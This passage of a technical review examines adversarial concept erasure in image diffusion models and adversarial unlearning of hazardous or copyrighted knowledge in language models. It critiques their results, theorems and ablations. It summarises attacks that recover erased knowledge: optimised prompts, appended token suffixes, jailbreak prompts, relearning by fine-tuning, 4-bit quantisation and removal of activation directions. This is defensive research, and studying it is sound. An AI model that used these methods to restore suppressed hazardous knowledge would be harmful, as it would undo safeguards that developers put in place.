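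### AdvAnchor's search

AdvAnchor builds its anchor by adding a perturbation only to the embedding of the concept's words in the prompt. It searches for a perturbation that changes the original model's prediction. Training then moves the edited model's prediction for the unaltered prompt towards the original model's prediction for the altered prompt $c_a$.

Zhao and colleagues measure the change in two ways:

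$$s_{\text{whole}}=\cos\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid c_a),\,\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid c_e)\big)$$

$$s_{\text{effect}}=\cos\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid c_a)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\varnothing),\;\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

The search lowers one of these cosines until it reaches zero, where the two vectors are at right angles, or until it has taken 30 steps. (The published algorithm defines its loss as the negative cosine but stops when that loss is zero or less. Followed literally, it would stop after one step, so an implementation should test the cosine itself.)

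Subtracting the blank prediction makes a large difference because all predictions for the same noisy latent estimate the same noise, and so have much in common whatever the prompt. $s_{\text{whole}}$ therefore starts high, and reducing it to zero would require a prediction that no longer describes the noise at all. $s_{\text{effect}}$ removes the shared part, so the search can stop once the altered prompt no longer moves the prediction towards the concept. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that a search using $s_{\text{effect}}$ stops quickly and gains little from extra steps, while one using $s_{\text{whole}}$ keeps producing stronger anchors.

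They erased nine artists' styles one at a time and used a classifier to identify the styles in the results:

| Method | Erased style recognised | Other styles recognised | FID on other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0 |
| ESD | 2.8% | 87.1% | 114.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 20.9% | 94.2% | 80.8 |
| AdvAnchor, $s_{\text{whole}}$ | 4.2% | 94.1% | 107.0 |
| AdvAnchor, $s_{\text{effect}}$ | 10.2% | 95.8% | 75.4 |

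(FID here measures the distance from the original model's images.) With $s_{\text{whole}}$, AdvAnchor erases styles almost as thoroughly as ESD on average and preserves other styles better. However, it failed on Van Gogh's style, which the classifier still recognised in 34% of images, compared with 4.8% for ESD. For nine kinds of object, the same version erases more thoroughly than ESD and preserves other objects better. The classifier recognised 3.1% of erased objects, compared with 5.9% for ESD, and 85.7% of other objects, compared with 81.0%.

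Zhao and colleagues also treat a high FID on the erased style as a sign of thorough erasure, and $s_{\text{whole}}$ scores 417 to ESD's 310. But incoherent images would also score highly, and $s_{\text{whole}}$ seems likely to produce some because it rewards predictions that fit no image.

For nudity, raising the limit from 20 search steps to 50 cut the number of explicit images from 205 to 95, compared with 815 for the original model. FID on other content worsened from 22.7 to 25.0, although recognition of other objects rose slightly, from 53.3% to 54.2%. AdvAnchor protects other content only by keeping the prediction for a blank prompt unchanged. It also trains only the cross-attention layers, for just 50 steps, which may partly explain why it retains other content well.

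"Adversarial" in AdvAnchor's name refers to the search for the erasure target. Zhao and colleagues don't test the erased models against adversarial prompts, so their results show better retention and better erasure on ordinary prompts, but not whether the erasure is robust.

### AEGIS's learned target

AEGIS keeps ESD's reversed guidance but computes it from a learned prompt $c'$ instead of the concept's name:

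$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big]$$

The search adjusts one token placed before the concept's prompt. Each step is

$$c'\leftarrow c'-\beta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{c'}\Big(\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid c')-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c_e)\rVert_2^2+\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid c_e)\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

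AEGIS looks for a prompt whose prediction in the original model is close to the predictions that the original model and the current edited model make for the concept. It moves this prompt towards the concept because the target formula then reverses the direction, whereas AdvAnchor moves its anchor away from the concept because the model will imitate the anchor.

Li and colleagues argue that the learned prompt represents the centre of a group of related words better than "nudity" does. A short calculation suggests that it also weakens the erasure target. The search minimises the sum of squared distances to the concept's original prediction and the edited model's prediction, and this sum is smallest at their midpoint. Suppose the blank prediction is at 0, the concept's original prediction at 1 and ESD's usual target at −1. If the edited model's prediction is at $s$, an exact search puts the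 learned prompt at $(1+s)/2$ and the target at $-(1+s)/2$. Training settles where $s=-(1+s)/2$, which gives $s=-1/3$ instead of ESD's usual −1.

With an exact search, the learned target would therefore start where ESD's does and end much closer to the blank prediction. That should damage other content less, but it doesn't explain why attacks fail more often. The real search is far from exact, so the target also varies during training, which may contribute to the robustness.

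In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues took ten search steps for each target and added the learned target to two existing methods. These are the success rates of UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity prompts:

| Training input | ESD's target | Learned target |
|---|---|---|
| Concept's plain prompt (ESD) | 76.05% | 26.06% |
| Adversarial prompts (AdvUnlearn) | 64.79% | 5.63% |

Changing the target lowers ESD's rate by 50 points, while adversarial prompts alone lower it by only 11. Combining the two changes also works well. (The paper's text lists a gain of 59.16 points for ESD, but that is the difference between AdvUnlearn's two rates.) On the same prompts without an attack, the learned target cuts the failure rate from 20.42% to 6.38% for ESD and from 15.45% to 1.41% for AdvUnlearn. The test does not include FID or CLIP scores for these models.

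### Correcting the gradient

A better target does not stop erasure from interfering with retention. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction*, address this with gradient surgery, a technique from multi-task learning. If the inner product of the erasure gradient $g_e$ and the retention gradient $g_r$ is zero or positive, the model uses $g_e$ unchanged. If it is negative, the model uses

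$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert_2^2}\,g_r$$

With the default $\omega=1$, this removes the entire component of $g_e$ that would raise the retention loss. The retention loss is the ordinary denoising loss on images of the anchor concept, such as cats when the erased concept is "Grumpy Cat".

Their method, DoCo, also trains a discriminator, whereas AdvUnlearn has no such second network. The discriminator learns to distinguish partly denoised latents for the erased concept from those for the anchor, while the denoiser learns to make them indistinguishable. After DoCo erased the cartoon character Snoopy, a CLIP-based classifier recognised Snoopy in 35.8% of images, Mickey Mouse in 89.2% and SpongeBob in 87.2%. After ESD erased Snoopy, the rates were 38.6%, 31.7% and 39.2%, respectively.

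In their ablation, Wu and colleagues found that an ordinary retention loss protected other characters but weakened the erasure. The gradient correction balanced retention and erasure better. They tested prompts strongly related to the erased concept, such as "Starry Night" for Van Gogh, but no optimised prompts.

AEGIS uses the same correction without retained images or prompts. Its retention loss penalizes weight changes by half the squared distance from the original weights, so its gradient is $g_r=\theta-\theta_0$.

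Suppose the erasure gradient is $(1,0)$ and the retention gradient is $(-1,1)$. Their inner product is $-1$, so they conflict, and the squared length of $g_r$ is 2. The correction therefore adds $\tfrac{\omega}{2}(-1,1)$ to $g_e$:

- With $\omega=1$, the corrected gradient is $(0.5,0.5)$. Its inner product with $g_r$ is zero, so the two are orthogonal.
- With $\omega=0.5$, it is $(0.75,0.25)$. Its inner product with $g_r$ is $-0.5$, so half the conflict remains.

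In AEGIS, $g_r$ is also the displacement of the weights from their original values. In this example, their squared distance from the original is 2. A step of size 0.1 raises it to 2.21 without the correction, 2.106 with $\omega=0.5$ and 2.005 with $\omega=1$. With full correction, the weights can thus still move, but their distance from the original stays almost constant. The fully corrected step also lowers the erasure loss only half as fast as the uncorrected one.

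The correction is equivalent to an ordinary penalty on weight changes, except that the algorithm recalculates the penalty's strength at every step. Unlike a penalty on retained prompts, it needs no extra runs of the denoiser.

### Keeping the correction weak at first

Early in training, successive erasure gradients are similar and $g_r$ points almost directly against them, so full correction would cancel nearly the whole update. AEGIS therefore starts with $\omega=0$ and changes it in steps of $\mu=0.1$, keeping it between 0 and 1.

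Li and colleagues say that $\omega$ rises as the gradients begin to conflict, but their published formula does not do this. Leaving out a positive factor that cannot affect the sign, it is

$$\omega_\tau=\omega_{\tau-1}-\mu\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\langle g_e^{(\tau)},g_r^{(\tau-1)}\rangle\,\langle g_e^{(\tau-1)},g_r^{(\tau-1)}\rangle\Big)$$

The weights barely move in one step, so $g_r$ is almost the same at $\tau-1$ and $\tau$. If the gradients conflict at both steps, both inner products are negative, so their product is positive and $\omega$ falls. $\omega$ rises only when a conflict follows a step without one. Under constant conflict, $\omega$ would stay at zero and the correction would never start.

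The formula chooses $\omega$ to lower the erasure loss, but the correction slows erasure. Anyone using AEGIS should check the rule in the released code and log $\omega$ during training. A simple ramp from 0 to 1 would match the paper's description and be easier to control.

### What the theorems establish

Li and colleagues support the correction with two theorems. One states that training with the correction converges either to a minimum of the erasure loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. The theorem assumes that the erasure loss is convex, but a denoiser's loss is not. The target and the adversarial prompt also change at every iteration, so training doesn't minimise a single fixed function.

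They acknowledge the problem with convexity and suggest reading the result as a local guide. A weaker statement does hold at each step. If $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients, then

$$\langle g_e,\hat g\rangle=\lVert g_e\rVert_2^2\,(1-\omega\cos^2\phi)\ge0$$

A sufficiently small plain gradient step along $\hat g$ therefore lowers the current erasure loss, unless the correction has cancelled the update completely. (The appendix gives the inner product as $\lVert g_e\rVert_2^2$, without the factor in brackets. In the worked example that would be 1, but the correct value with $\omega=1$ is 0.5.)

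The other theorem states that a corrected step leaves the retention loss no higher than an uncorrected one. It requires a number $\ell$, a lower bound on the curvature of the retention loss, to satisfy

$$\ell\ge L\,\frac{\lVert g_e-g_r\rVert_2^2}{\lVert g_e+g_r\rVert_2^2}+\frac{2}{\alpha},\qquad \ell<L$$

where $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. AEGIS uses $\alpha=0.00001$, so $2/\alpha$ is 200,000. But the retention loss is quadratic, with a curvature of 1 in every direction, so $\ell$ can't exceed 1. The condition cannot hold at the learning rate used.

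A smaller problem would remain at any learning rate. When the gradients conflict, $g_e-g_r$ is longer than $g_e+g_r$, so the fraction is greater than 1 (it is 5 in the worked example) and $\ell$ would have to exceed $L$. When the gradients don't conflict, AEGIS makes no correction and the two steps are identical. The theorem therefore doesn't support the method in the cases where the correction applies.

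Its conclusion is nevertheless true for plain gradient steps, and the proof is short. The retention loss after a step along $\hat g$ is

$$\tfrac12\lVert g_r\rVert_2^2-\alpha\langle g_r,\hat g\rangle+\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\lVert\hat g\rVert_2^2$$

The correction makes $\langle g_r,\hat g\rangle$ less negative and never makes $\hat g$ longer than $g_e$, so it cannot increase this value. However, AEGIS trains with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately, so the update may no longer have these properties. Even without Adam, the result concerns the distance between weights, and a short distance doesn't guarantee good images.

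### Results and ablations

The experiments provide better support than the theorems. Li and colleagues trained the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 1,000 iterations. In each iteration, they took one search step for the adversarial prompt and one for the target, starting from the previous iteration's values.

| Erased concept | ASR, P4D | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
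|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 | 0.303 |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 12% | 10% | 17.25 | 0.310 |
| Church | 28% | 6% | 8% | 19.06 | 0.305 |

For nudity, AEGIS has the lowest rate of all the methods compared under each attack. SalUn comes closest overall, with 19.86% under P4D and 7.04% under Ring-A-Bell, but its FID is far worse. AEGIS is weaker against P4D for the other two concepts, although P4D uses the same kind of loss that AEGIS trains against. (For Van Gogh, the paper claims gains of 12 and 18 points over AdvUnlearn. Those are the gaps to STEREO, and the gaps to its AdvUnlearn baseline are 22 and 26.)

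AEGIS was also less robust on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 26.76% of nudity prompts, 28% of Van Gogh prompts and 16% of church prompts. It still did better than the seven other methods tested on that model, though SalUn and STEREO weren't among them. Li and colleagues suspect that the different text encoder and training data make concepts harder to separate, but they didn't test this.

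The ablations for nudity on version 1.4 show what each part contributes:

| Version | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AEGIS | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.305 |
| $\omega$ fixed at 1 | 14.08% | 17.31 | 0.308 |
| No gradient correction | 26.24% | 19.84 | 0.284 |
| Retained COCO prompts, no weight penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 | 0.295 |
| No learned target | 52.11% | 17.54 | 0.305 |

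(The full model's CLIP score is 0.303 in the main comparison and 0.305 here.) The learned target has by far the largest effect on robustness. Removing the gradient correction makes all three scores worse, which suggests that the correction does more than trade one goal for the other. But the paper doesn't give the strength of the constant penalty that replaced it. Because the correction is a penalty of varying strength, a badly chosen constant could account for much of the difference. A fair comparison would try several constants.

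Fixing $\omega$ at 1 slightly improves both quality scores and lets about eight more attacks succeed. Li and colleagues claim that a changing $\omega$ is better for both robustness and retention, but their figures show a trade-off between the two.

### Whether the trade-off disappears

On nudity, AEGIS is far more robust than ESD, with a slightly better FID and almost the same CLIP score. The advantage over AdvUnlearn is less general. The paper's baseline is the weaker denoiser version, so the more useful comparison is with the text-encoder results that Zhang and colleagues published for the same attack:

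| Erased concept | AEGIS: ASR | AEGIS: FID | AEGIS: CLIP score | AdvUnlearn: ASR | AdvUnlearn: FID | AdvUnlearn: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.303 | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| Van Gogh's style | 12% | 17.25 | 0.310 | 2% | 16.96 | 0.308 |
| Church | 6% | 19.06 | 0.305 | 6% | 18.06 | 0.305 |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 19.84 | 0.306 | 8% | 17.92 | 0.305 |
| Parachute | 16% | 17.78 | 0.301 | 14% | 17.78 | 0.306 |
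| Tench | 6% | 17.26 | 0.303 | 4% | 17.26 | 0.307 |

AEGIS is better only for nudity. For the other five concepts, AdvUnlearn is at least as robust and has an equal or better FID, though several of the differences are too small to matter. The FIDs for parachutes and tench match to the second decimal, which may be due to a copying error in the later paper.

AEGIS therefore reaches a better balance for the concept that has been hardest to erase robustly, but the trade-off remains. Its FID and CLIP score are worse than the original model's for all six concepts, and Li and colleagues list this as a limitation. A stronger correction in AEGIS protects quality but reduces robustness. AdvAnchor shows a similar pattern on FID when its search runs longer.

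The remaining loss could also be larger than these scores suggest. Li and colleagues measure retention only on COCO captions, and a penalty on weight changes doesn't specifically protect concepts close to the erased one. They also don't test CCE, the attack that was most successful against AdvUnlearn.

AEGIS changes the denoiser, so nobody can undo the erasure just by restoring the original text encoder. It is also much faster than AdvUnlearn. On one RTX A6000, Li and colleagues measured 2.0 hours for AEGIS, 1.0 for ESD and 31.2 for AdvUnlearn with 30 attack steps.

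The learned target is the part most worth trying in other methods, because it contributed most to robustness and caused no clear loss of quality in the ablation. A natural next experiment is to use it when training the text encoder with AdvUnlearn, keeping the retention loss and adjusting its weight until the CLIP score matches the standard version's.

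## Applying adversarial unlearning to language models

A language model writes by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Developers may want it to forget a body of text, such as a series of novels, or a field of knowledge, such as methods of cyberattack. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal result as the model that developers would get by retraining without the unwanted data. It uses "utility" to mean the model's ability to answer everything else accurately, which corresponds to retention in image models.

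Most methods for language models perturb the activations, the vectors that one layer passes to the next, rather than the prompt. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so an optimiser can't improve them in small steps and has to test many replacements. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, compared the compute needed on a related task, teaching a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Training against optimised prompts took 6,558 times as many passes through the network as ordinary refusal training, while their own method, which perturbs activations, took nine times as many.

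### Latent adversarial training

Earlier versions of latent adversarial training used an untargeted attack, which only pushed the model away from the desired answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted attack, which for unlearning pushes the model toward the text it should forget.

Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that turns text into activations and $g_\theta$ the part that turns activations into token probabilities. For a forget text with tokens $t_1,t_2,\dots$, the attack looks for the perturbation that makes the text most likely:

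$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\;-\sum_j\log P\big(t_j\mid g_\theta(f_\theta(t_{<j})+\delta)\big)$$

The defence step then holds $\delta$ fixed and changes the weights to lower

$$-\sum_j\log\Big(1-P\big(t_j\mid g_\theta(f_\theta(t_{<j})+\delta)\big)\Big)\;-\;\sum_j\log P\big(s_j\mid g_\theta(f_\theta(s_{<j}))\big)$$

The first sum falls as the forget text becomes less likely despite the perturbation, and it levels off near zero once the text is very unlikely. Plain gradient ascent, which maximises the prediction error on the forget text, has no such limit. The second sum is the ordinary training loss on a retained text $s$, with no perturbation.

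Sheshadri and colleagues also interleave batches of ordinary chat data, again unperturbed, because training was unstable without them. The alternative is to penalise changes in the model's predictions on that data, much as AdvUnlearn does with retained prompts. The penalty generally worked better in their refusal experiments. They suggest it helps most when the chat data is worse than what the model would write itself, since ordinary training would teach the model to copy the worse text.

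In those experiments, training against an untargeted attack harmed general performance less than training against a targeted one, but it left the model much less robust to two of the six attacks tested.

The first unlearning experiment used Llama2-7B-chat and the Harry Potter books. It started from a method called Who's Harry Potter, which fine-tunes the model on a version of the books that replaces distinctive details with generic ones. A contrastive version also trains the model to give the original text a lower probability, and the final version adds the latent attack. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and a score for familiarity with Harry Potter under four methods of extracting that knowledge.

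| Model | MMLU | Questions in Spanish | Jailbreak prompts | Summary supplied | Excerpt supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 46.3% | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Contrastive version | 45.6% | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Contrastive, latent attack | 43.9% | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

The latent attack lowers familiarity in every column, although the simpler methods had already removed most of it. Adding the attack lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, though Sheshadri and colleagues say it doesn't sacrifice performance on other topics. Guessing among MMLU's four options scores 25%. Of the original model's score above that level, the contrastive version lost about 5% and the adversarial version lost about 13%.

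The reported trade-off is smaller in a variant that trains small added modules (low-rank adapters) and rescales the perturbation. However, the gap closed because the MMLU score of the contrastive version without the attack dropped to 43.2%, while the adversarial model's score hardly changed, at 44.0%.

The other experiment used the model Zephyr-7B and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. The effect on utility depended on which unlearning method the attack was added to. Adding it to a form of gradient ascent lowered biology accuracy from 37.4% to 26.9%, close to guessing, and raised accuracy on the general test AGIEval from 30.2% to 32.1%. The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 39.5% on AGIEval. RMU, which pushes the activations for forget text towards a random vector, already worked better than gradient ascent without the attack. Adding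 the attack to RMU lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 28.4% to 24.4%, but also lowered AGIEval by 2.1 points and MMLU by 1.2.

### Latent Adversarial Unlearning

In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method, Latent Adversarial Unlearning, which perturbs only the fourth layer and takes six attack steps per batch. They added it to gradient ascent and to negative preference optimisation (NPO). Both make the forget text less likely, but NPO slows down before it ruins the model.

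Their main test, RWKU, asks a model to forget a famous person, such as Stephen King, and then asks about that person and about neighbouring subjects. The first three scores measure how far the answers overlap with the correct ones. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Forgotten person | Forgotten person, adversarial questions | Neighbouring subjects | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
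| Original model | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 | 53.7 | 704.6 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 35.3 | 75.1 | 56.7 | 695.9 |
| NPO, latent attack | 15.5 | 12.0 | 63.3 | 56.8 | 663.1 |
| NPO, latent attack, retained text | 21.4 | 16.5 | 70.5 | 52.4 | 705.2 |

The latent attack removes another 25 points of knowledge about the person, but also 12 points about neighbouring subjects. Training on retained text as well restores seven of those 12 points and brings back only six of the 25. This is a much better trade-off than in AdvUnlearn's denoiser, where the retention loss removed most of the added robustness. However, the adversarial questions here are hand-written rather than optimised against the model, so the two results measure different things.

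Yuan and colleagues claim that neighbouring knowledge falls by less than 11.6%, but their table shows a 15.7% reduction for NPO with the attack and no retained text. Gradient ascent did far worse on Llama-3.1, where adding the attack cut the neighbouring score from 41.4 to 24.3 and factuality from 48.7 to 28.8.

They also tested an attack that searches for a few extra tokens to add to the end of a question. After plain NPO, it recovered the forgotten knowledge for 55.2% of questions, even when the attacker had access only to the original model. Training with the latent perturbation roughly halved the attack's effect on the overlap score.

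One experiment varied the number of attack steps and included a control with zero steps, which the AdvUnlearn tests lack. In this control, training used only a small random vector, and the model still forgot more than with the non-adversarial method. Adding steps improved forgetting at first and then made it worse. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training with noise rather than from the search for an attack, at least for the one forgotten person in this experiment.

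### The gate and the orthogonality term in AGT-AO

*AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from AEGIS, combines a latent attack with two methods for limiting the damage. One controls when the attack runs, and the other discourages conflict between forgetting and retention.

The algorithm sets the gate's threshold at the end of the first of five training epochs, which includes no attacks. It records the length of the gradient of the whole training loss at that point and uses 60% of that length as the threshold. From then on, it attacks only when the current gradient is shorter than the threshold. Each attack takes four steps to find a perturbation to the activations of the forget text at layer 10 of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the weight update uses the perturbed activations. When the gradient is longer, the update still trains both forgetting and retention, but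 without a perturbation.

Li and colleagues reason that unlearning is unstable early on and that attacking the model at that stage could make it collapse. They treat a small gradient as a sign that the model has reached a flat region of the loss. This sign is imperfect because the loss can change slowly at the current weights and still curve sharply around them.

Unlike AdvUnlearn, AGT-AO uses the same loss for the attacker and the defender. This carries little risk here because the forget loss is high only when the model assigns the forgotten text a high probability, so incoherent output doesn't count as a successful attack.

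The orthogonality term depends on the gradient $g_f$ of the forget loss and the gradient $g_r$ of the retain loss:

$$\mathcal{R}=\begin{cases}\left(\dfrac{1-\cos(g_f,g_r)}{2}\right)^{\gamma} & \text{if } \langle g_f,g_r\rangle<0\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma=1$, the setting used, the term equals 1 when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. It falls towards 0.5 as they approach a right angle, then drops to zero. Unlike the gradient projection in AEGIS and DoCo, this term is part of the loss, so it moves the weights towards values where the two tasks conflict less. This requires differentiating through the gradients themselves, which takes a lot of computation in a large model. If an implementation treated the cosine as a fixed number, the term would only add a constant to the loss and would not affect training.

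In the main test, TOFU, researchers train a model on facts about invented authors and then try to make it forget 10% of the authors. Because these authors don't exist, they can also train a comparison model without any data about them. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value from a statistical comparison between the unlearned model and the comparison model, so zero is ideal. The Knowledge Unlearning Ratio (KUR) averages four measures of remaining memory. Researchers score fluency with a classifier that detects gibberish.

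| Llama2-7B-chat | Forget quality | KUR | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −46.91 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| RMU | −14.20 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Latent adversarial training | −12.50 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| AGT-AO | −9.43 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

AGT-AO forgets the most of these methods without any loss of utility. But a KUR of 0.01 is far below the retrained model's 0.29, so it does not behave like a model that never met the authors. In the printed examples, it apologises and says that it has no information about the person. Such refusals suit hazardous knowledge. They are less suitable for someone who wants all trace of their data gone, because a refusal can reveal that the developer targeted the name. (For one baseline, the table gives a KUR of 1.44, which is impossible for an average of four shares,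 so the figures need checking against the code.)

The ablations are most informative next to a baseline called SimNPO, which uses nearly the same forget and retain losses without the attack or the orthogonality term:

| Latent attack | Orthogonality term | Forget quality | KUR | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (SimNPO) | No | −13.96 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Yes | No | −10.00 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| No | Yes | −31.59 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
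| Yes | Yes | −9.43 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Yes, without the gate | Yes | −20.44 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Adding only the attack improves forgetting but lowers utility from 0.52 to 0.39, the same pattern as in AdvUnlearn. Adding the orthogonality term as well raises utility to 0.59. Replacing that term with strict projection gives a utility of 0.47, so the softer constraint did better here.

Adding only the orthogonality term to SimNPO gives an odd result. The model retains as much of the target knowledge as it did before unlearning, although SimNPO alone had removed most of it. The term apparently protects the model so strongly that it blocks ordinary unlearning, yet adding the attack as well reduces KUR to almost zero. Repeating the comparison with several weights on the term would show whether this large interaction depends on the particular settings.

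The gate mainly helps the model forget, which is not the benefit that motivated it. Without the gate, fluency falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and the model retains much of what it should forget. The ablation removes the whole gate, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the attack-free first epoch and how much from the threshold. A developer could start with the attack-free epoch alone, which is simpler and resembles RACE's practice of erasing first and hardening afterwards.

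### What utility scores miss

A multiple-choice test such as MMLU usually checks which of four options the model assigns the highest probability. The model doesn't have to write a sentence, so a damaged model can still do well. On TOFU, NPO with retained text has a utility of 0.53, not far below the original model's 0.59, but a fluency of 0.16. It would look like a reasonable choice if judged by utility alone.

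In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain how RMU can produce such text. When RMU moves the activations to a random vector, the scores for the next token also become partly random. The model is then less confident in any token and writes wrong or meaningless answers. That may be acceptable for forbidden questions, but not for a harmless question whose activations shift in the same way.

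RWKU's fluency score measures how varied the word sequences in a model's answers are, so it detects repetition but not false statements. When the latent attack on Llama-3.1 cut factuality to 28.8, fluency rose slightly, from 726.6 to 730.1. The gibberish classifier used for AGT-AO would also accept a well-written false statement.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) offers a more precise definition. It separates tokens that carry facts from those that carry grammar, and counts fluency as preserved if, at each grammatical position $t$,

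$$-\log p_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\le\;-\log p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\delta_G$$

where $\delta_G$ is a small tolerance. This makes it possible to forget a name while keeping the sentence around it intact. The condition always supplies the correct preceding words $y_{<t}$, however, so it can't detect a model that falls into a loop when it continues from its own words.

As with COCO captions, averages hide damage close to the forgotten subject. In tests by Li and colleagues, latent adversarial training lowered cybersecurity accuracy on WMDP from 44.0% to 26.4% and overall MMLU accuracy by only 2.2 points. But accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions, which are meant to be harmless, fell from 65% to 46%. AGT-AO scored 68% on them. Although there are only 100 of these questions, the 19-point drop is large enough to be convincing evidence of damage. AGT-AO's three-point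 gain over the original model could easily be chance.

A better test would have the model write full answers to questions on neighbouring and unrelated subjects, and check for errors, repetition and needless refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues did some of this in their refusal experiments, where they graded written answers with MT-Bench and counted how often the model complied with harmless requests, but they report neither measure for unlearning. Needless refusals are an obvious risk for AGT-AO, since a model trained with it learns to refuse. The example meant to show that the model retains other news stories doesn't address this, because it repeats a question from the forget set, which the model declines to answer.

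Attack success rates also need careful interpretation. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) counts an attack as successful when a judge gives the response a leakage score above 0.2. Changing that threshold changes the success rate even when the model stays the same, as does changing the nudity detector's threshold in image tests.

### Robustness to prompts and to renewed fine-tuning

An attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune the model on a little of the forgotten material, which is called relearning. A model that resists every prompt may still relearn quickly, because perturbing activations during training simulates unusual inputs but doesn't directly simulate changes to the weights.

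Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by retraining each model on only two examples from the forget set. On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for methods without the latent attack and 59.9% for methods with it. They conclude that the attack makes models more resistant to relearning. The underlying accuracies suggest a more limited benefit:

| Method and subject | Before relearning | After relearning | Points regained |
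|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 |
| Gradient ascent with latent attack, biology | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 |
| RMU with latent attack, cybersecurity | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 |

In these pairs, the adversarially trained models regained at least as many points as the others. They closed a smaller share of the gap because they started lower. They still ended with less of the hazardous knowledge, which is useful, but these results don't show that latent adversarial training slows relearning.

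The most direct counterpart for relearning is to perturb the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a method based on sharpness-aware minimisation, which has the general form

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\xi)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

where $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$ are the forget and retain losses. The inner step finds the small weight change $\xi$ that best restores the forgotten material, and the outer step trains the model to withstand it. According to the survey, NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum, where a small change in the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. Training for a smoother minimum also helps against jailbreak prompts.

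*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers another explanation. Existing methods separate forgotten from retained material mainly along the dominant directions in the activations, and relearning easily reverses those changes. Its method, MCU, also separates them along minor directions. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, MCU gives markedly lower accuracy after relearning while maintaining utility.

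Training on perturbed activations may still help indirectly. In tests by Li and colleagues, models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered more than 60% of their accuracy within 20 relearning steps, while those unlearned with AGT-AO recovered more slowly than those unlearned with RMU or latent adversarial training. Even a model that never saw the material would learn something from new examples, so a better standard than zero recovery is to compare how fast an unlearned model and a retrained model learn the same text, as *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) does.

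Weights can also change without hostile intent. Developers often store them at lower precision to save memory, and Li and colleagues found that 4-bit storage brought back forgotten text in several baselines. They report increases in recall of more than 1,900%, a figure that is so large partly because recall is near zero after unlearning.

As in image models, knowledge can survive in a model that resists optimised prompts. Dang and colleagues show that RMU makes it hard for an attacker's optimiser to find useful steps, so an attack may fail because the search was poor, even though the knowledge remains. The cyber-defence survey cites an attack that removed certain directions from an unlearned model's activations without changing its weights. The attack restored accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

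### What carries over from image models

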